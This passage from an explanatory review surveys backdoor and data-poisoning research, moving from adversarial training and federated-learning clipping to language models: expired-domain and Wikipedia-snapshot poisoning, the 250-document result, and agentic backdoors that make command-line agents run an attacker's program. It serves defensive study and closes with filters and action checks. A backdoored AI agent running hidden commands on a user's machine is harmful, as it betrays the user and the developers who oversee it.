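The effect persisted with fewer poisoned images and smaller patches. At a poisoning rate of 1%, success on CIFAR-10 rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

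Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each model learns. An ordinary model can rely on faint patterns that are useful but easy to disturb. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the model learns features that survive small changes. A solid patch survives them easily and always appears with the target label. Maps of which pixels mattered most to each model supported this explanation. However, a less conspicuous trigger that only removed the blue from a small area also became more effective, so a trigger's visibility to people does not fully explain the effect.

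Training for a certificate against adversarial examples also made models more vulnerable to backdoors. Weng and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%, even though the method could certify 84.1% of the clean test images against adversarial changes. A certificate for bounded changes to the test input does not protect against a trigger outside the bound.

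Later work suggests that the outcome depends on which changes the developer trains against. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds and sizes of change. Training on images with spatial distortions, which move pixels around instead of altering their colours slightly, gave notable protection against common patch attacks. The paper also proposed a mixture of methods to cover a wider range of triggers. These results are consistent with those of Weng and colleagues, who trained against small ℓ∞ changes and attacked with patches far outside that limit. A developer would have to guess the kind of trigger in advance or use several kinds of adversarial training at once.

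Adversarial training also affects other defences. Weng and colleagues used trigger inversion and then retrained the model to ignore the trigger. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained model, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary one. Two methods that look for poisoned images before the final training did worse with adversarial training, and their detection rates fell from 82% and 100% to about 50% at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10. In both comparisons, the ordinary models faced attacks that used wrong labels and the adversarially trained ones faced clean-label attacks, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

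### Clipping updates in federated learning

The norm bounds discussed so far are assumptions about the attacker's behavior. In federated learning, a developer can enforce a bound. Many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server averages these updates without receiving the data, so the developer can't inspect anyone's images or labels.

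Without a limit, one dishonest participant among 100 can multiply their update by 100 and cancel out the effect of averaging. To prevent this, the server can clip each update Δᵢ to a maximum length M:

Δᵢ′ = Δᵢ · min(1, M / ‖Δᵢ‖₂).

If each participant's update is limited to size M, no participant in a round of n can move the average by more than M/n, whatever they did to their data. However, this only limits changes to the model's parameters, and a small change may be enough to plant a backdoor.

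Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that clipping, together with a little random noise, stopped the attacks they tested without reducing overall accuracy. Their attackers tried to make the model misclassify digits handwritten by certain people. The honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same kind, so their updates pulled the model back towards the right answer.

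Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails*, subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their attackers chose unusual inputs that honest participants were unlikely to have, such as aeroplanes in the colours of one airline, which the model learned to call trucks. Little in the honest data contradicted the mistake, so a small push in each round could be enough. The attackers also kept their own updates within the permitted length while training, which left the server nothing to clip. (Both papers call these attacks backdoors, although the attacker adds no trigger to the image.)

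The two results are compatible, since the first attack competes with honest data and the second mostly avoids it. Clipping limits how fast an attacker can change the model, but whether the change lasts depends on how often honest updates undo it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues add that a stricter defence might also reject honest participants whose data is unusual, which would make the model less fair to them.

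Later research supported parts of both positions. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) found that simple defences such as clipping worked well in realistic large systems, where attackers control only a tiny share of the participants. It studied attacks that reduce overall accuracy, and honest updates constantly counteract these. *Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last longer by mainly changing parameters that honest updates barely change. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total length of an update, not which parameters it changes.

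In *FLIP* (2022), honest participants search for possible triggers and train their copies of the model to resist them. In a test with a simple classifier and a single round of poisoning, this reduced the number of triggered images on which the attack succeeded from 5,816 to 476 out of 9,020. The number of clean images classified correctly also fell, from 8,843 to 8,458 out of 10,000. The defense depends on finding something close to the attacker's trigger, and it gives the honest participants more work.

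Clipping can also be the first step towards a certificate. Once the server has limited the length of each participant's update, it can add enough Gaussian noise to hide any one participant's influence, as RAB does with bounded changes to images. This combination is the basis of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Rose and Oprea cite work from 2023 that used differential privacy to derive robustness guarantees for federated learning.

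Saxena and colleagues apply the same principle to ordinary training with DP-SGD, an algorithm that clips each example's effect on every training step and then adds noise. Because the algorithm itself limits each example's effect, the attacker may insert any example, and the certificate needs no ε_f. It still assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker controls, since each additional example can change a training step by as much as the clipping limit allows.

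## What limits the attacker when the data is text?

An attacker who targets a language model can usually write entire documents, so limiting the change to each training example does little to constrain them. Researchers instead limit the number of poisoned documents, and separately measure how natural the poisoned text looks and how often its trigger appears by accident.

### Why pixel norms do not carry over

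A colour value in an image can change by one step out of 255 without anyone noticing, but text has no such small steps. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an ID number. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 5,001 may have nothing in common with token 5,000. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and distances between embeddings carry some meaning. But almost none of the points between two embeddings correspond to real tokens, so an attacker can't write them as text. Readers can also perceive every change to a text, as Alzantot and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*.

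For text, the closest equivalent of the ℓ0 norm is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Deleting "not" and a space from "The drug is not safe" takes four edits and reverses the meaning, while replacing the whole sentence with "This medicine is dangerous" takes many more and keeps the meaning roughly the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, warns that changes that alter the meaning defeat the purpose of an adversarial example, because the correct output changes too. Tramèr and colleagues had the same problem with images when changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

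Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed four separate limits. They illustrated them with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Meaning: "a winter's day" breaks this limit with one word.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one, although the meaning is still clear.
- Edit distance: heavy misspelling breaks this one, even if people can still read the line.
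- Non-suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" has the right meaning but doesn't sound like Shakespeare.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms and supposedly preserve meaning. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the meaning was unchanged. The average was 3.28 for the first attack and 2.70 for the second, while the researchers wanted at least 4. When they tightened the first attack's limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

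Those attacks alter a given text at test time. A poisoner who writes a new document has no original to stay close to, so limits on edit distance and change in meaning don't apply. The document only has to look ordinary enough to get into the training set.

### What researchers measure instead

| Measure | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | How many texts the attacker supplies | Ignores their length |
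| Share of tokens | How much of the training text comes from the attacker | Shrinks as the dataset grows, even if the attack still works |
| Edit distance or word overlap | How much an existing text changes | Ignores meaning |
| Perplexity | How fluent the text is | A fluent text can be false |
| Sentence similarity | How much of the original meaning remains | Needs an original text |
| Accidental activation rate | How often the trigger fires in ordinary use | Depends on what users write |

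Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ),

so fluent text gets a low score. *Kallima* (2022), a clean-label backdoor attack on text, combines perplexity with sentence similarity and a measure of word overlap, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. The sentences "The drug is not safe" and "The drug is safe" score 4/5, a high overlap for two opposite statements.

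The trigger's share of the text is a counterpart to the area of an image patch. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) defines this share as E·l_trigger / l_text, where l is length and E is the number of times the attacker has to insert the trigger, which may be several for long texts. For example, a one-word trigger that must be inserted three times into a 100-word review has a share of 3%.

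As with images, different scores can rank the same attacks differently. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) used a language model to rewrite the poisoned texts. The rewritten texts had an average perplexity of 41.73, about 104 lower than texts translated into another language and back, but the translated texts kept more of the original meaning.

None of the norms measure how often a trigger occurs naturally. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors in agents, which are language models that act through other software, and sent them 5,000 ordinary requests. One-word triggers fired by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of the requests, depending on the model. Two-word combinations did so on 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word combinations on 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% is only five requests, so the smallest figures are rough. When requests contained the trigger, the backdoor worked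 more than 94% of the time in every test.

If a service receives a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 unplanned activations a day. Users might notice and report them, as with Dao and colleagues' sunglasses.

### Getting text into a training set

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can alter some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked what this would cost. They began with image datasets whose publishers distribute only captions and web addresses, leaving users to download the pictures. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

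At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. In a test on their own copy of the data, Carlini and colleagues selected 1,000 images with suitable captions, from domains that cost up to $1,000 in total. They replaced these images, which made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

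Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia as a source of training text. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever is on a page when they are taken. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be captured before volunteers removed them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the image datasets and found none.

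Wikipedia is a tiny part of current training sets. In Dolma 3, an open dataset for language models, it supplies 0.067% of the documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comment sections across the web. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and simulated what would happen to an attacker's comments:

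1. 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
3. Of the pages that still contained them, 5.5% passed Dolma 3's filters.

Multiplying the three shares gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they could skip pages without comments. The real number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and many sites block automated comments. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters. Advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they did not work because their text was missing from the crawler's plain-text output.

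### A near-constant number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Since larger models train on more text, that assumption made them look harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models with each setup, 72 in total. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish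 after the trigger.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, with an increase of 50 as the threshold for noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest. One possible explanation for why 250 documents were enough at every size is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

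The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the output of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from English to German. In fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples that turns a raw model into an assistant, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

The order of the data had some effect. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each training step, the attack required more of them in total to succeed. They suggest that the model has to update its parameters on poisoned data a certain number of times for the attack to work.

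The finding has important limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that can be measured immediately after pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. The experiments did not test whether these backdoors would survive the full fine-tuning of a commercial assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant across a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes, but it might not stay constant for much larger models.

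### Ordinary triggers and rare strings

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and did include the later stages of training. Their backdoor was meant to make a command-line agent run the attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which at most 0.1% came from the attacker. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, through fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

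They compared two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary type of file path that might already exist on the target's computers, so a user could mention it in a normal request. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The table gives success rates with 0.1% poison after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, any success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare string, any success in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
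|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rates for 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rates better describe the risk in one request. Repeated tries also help the attacker less than they would if each try were independent. With the rare string on the largest model, a 1.8% chance per independent try would mean at least one success in 32 tries for about 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in certain requests and training runs.

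Across runs, the rate for 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest model.

The results show that a trigger does not have to be conspicuous to work, but not how much of the difference comes from the trigger itself. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where running an installation program is a plausible response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. A fair comparison would put both triggers in the same requests.

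Models trained without poison never ran the attacker's program. When the trigger was absent from the rare-string tasks, poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of tries. They never ran it on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. The control tests did not include setup requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how specific the ordinary trigger was.

NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both training and test data, but when the trigger is ordinary text, the victim supplies it and the attacker needs to control only the training data. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. If such paths are common at one company and rare elsewhere, the attacker can target that company without often activating the backdoor for other users.

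These attacks needed far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million short documents. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five setups that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the difference in document length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 2,500 of Hu's contain only slightly more text than 250 of Souly's. The behaviour in Hu and colleagues' study was also more specific, and it had to survive three more stages of training.

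The number of documents did not determine success in this study either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate for 32 tries was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens in this test, and 0.8% for the largest model, trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

### Pretraining data, fine-tuning data and published weights

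An attacker who can influence only the pretraining data can act anonymously by publishing text and waiting for a developer to collect it. But they don't know which documents the developer will collect, and every later stage of training may weaken the attack.

Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect of their poison, which had no trigger and was meant to make models favour one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the fine-tuning data and the measure of success, so it is hard to say which difference explains the opposite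 results.

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data, such as a contractor, works with a much smaller dataset and closer to the finished model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage.

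This attacker's backdoor still has to survive any later training stages. In the same study, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from the earlier stage, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments it made almost no difference, possibly because the preference data dealt with harmful requests. The first backdoor also concerned harmful requests, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor concerned running programs.

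Someone who publishes a model's weights for others to download controls all of the training, so the limits on documents and tokens no longer apply. They can also check that the backdoor works before releasing the model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this kind of backdoor is a learned response, not malicious code, so a malware scan of the downloaded files may miss it.

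### What filters can check

A developer can check that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's publisher collected it. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, which is a short code that changes if the item changes at all. The publishers of six datasets adopted this recommendation. The check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had often resized or recompressed the others.

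"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests holding back each Wikipedia snapshot so that editors have time to remove vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither this delay nor checking the data against a trusted original works for Common Crawl, which has no editors to correct it and no such original.

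Filters that examine the text itself mostly screen for poor quality. Dolma 3's filters check length, repetition, unusual symbols, language and general quality. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with the attacker's comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds but barely distinguished between them.

Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, can expose a strange trigger. ONION, a method described in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), deletes words from a sentence and looks for those whose removal makes it much more fluent. This works well against rare words inserted into normal sentences, but less well against fluent poison. In *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023), the poisoned texts had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a filter that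 discarded the least fluent texts would have removed clean ones first. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise by their format.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims in ordinary language survived. They suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

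If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to work, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. For example, if 250 documents suffice and the attacker gets 25,000 into the raw data, a filter that removes 98% of them still leaves 500.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions as well as the data. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent eventually has to issue a command, so the developer can restrict which commands it may run or require a person to approve risky ones. These checks also offer some protection to people who download a model and never see its training data.
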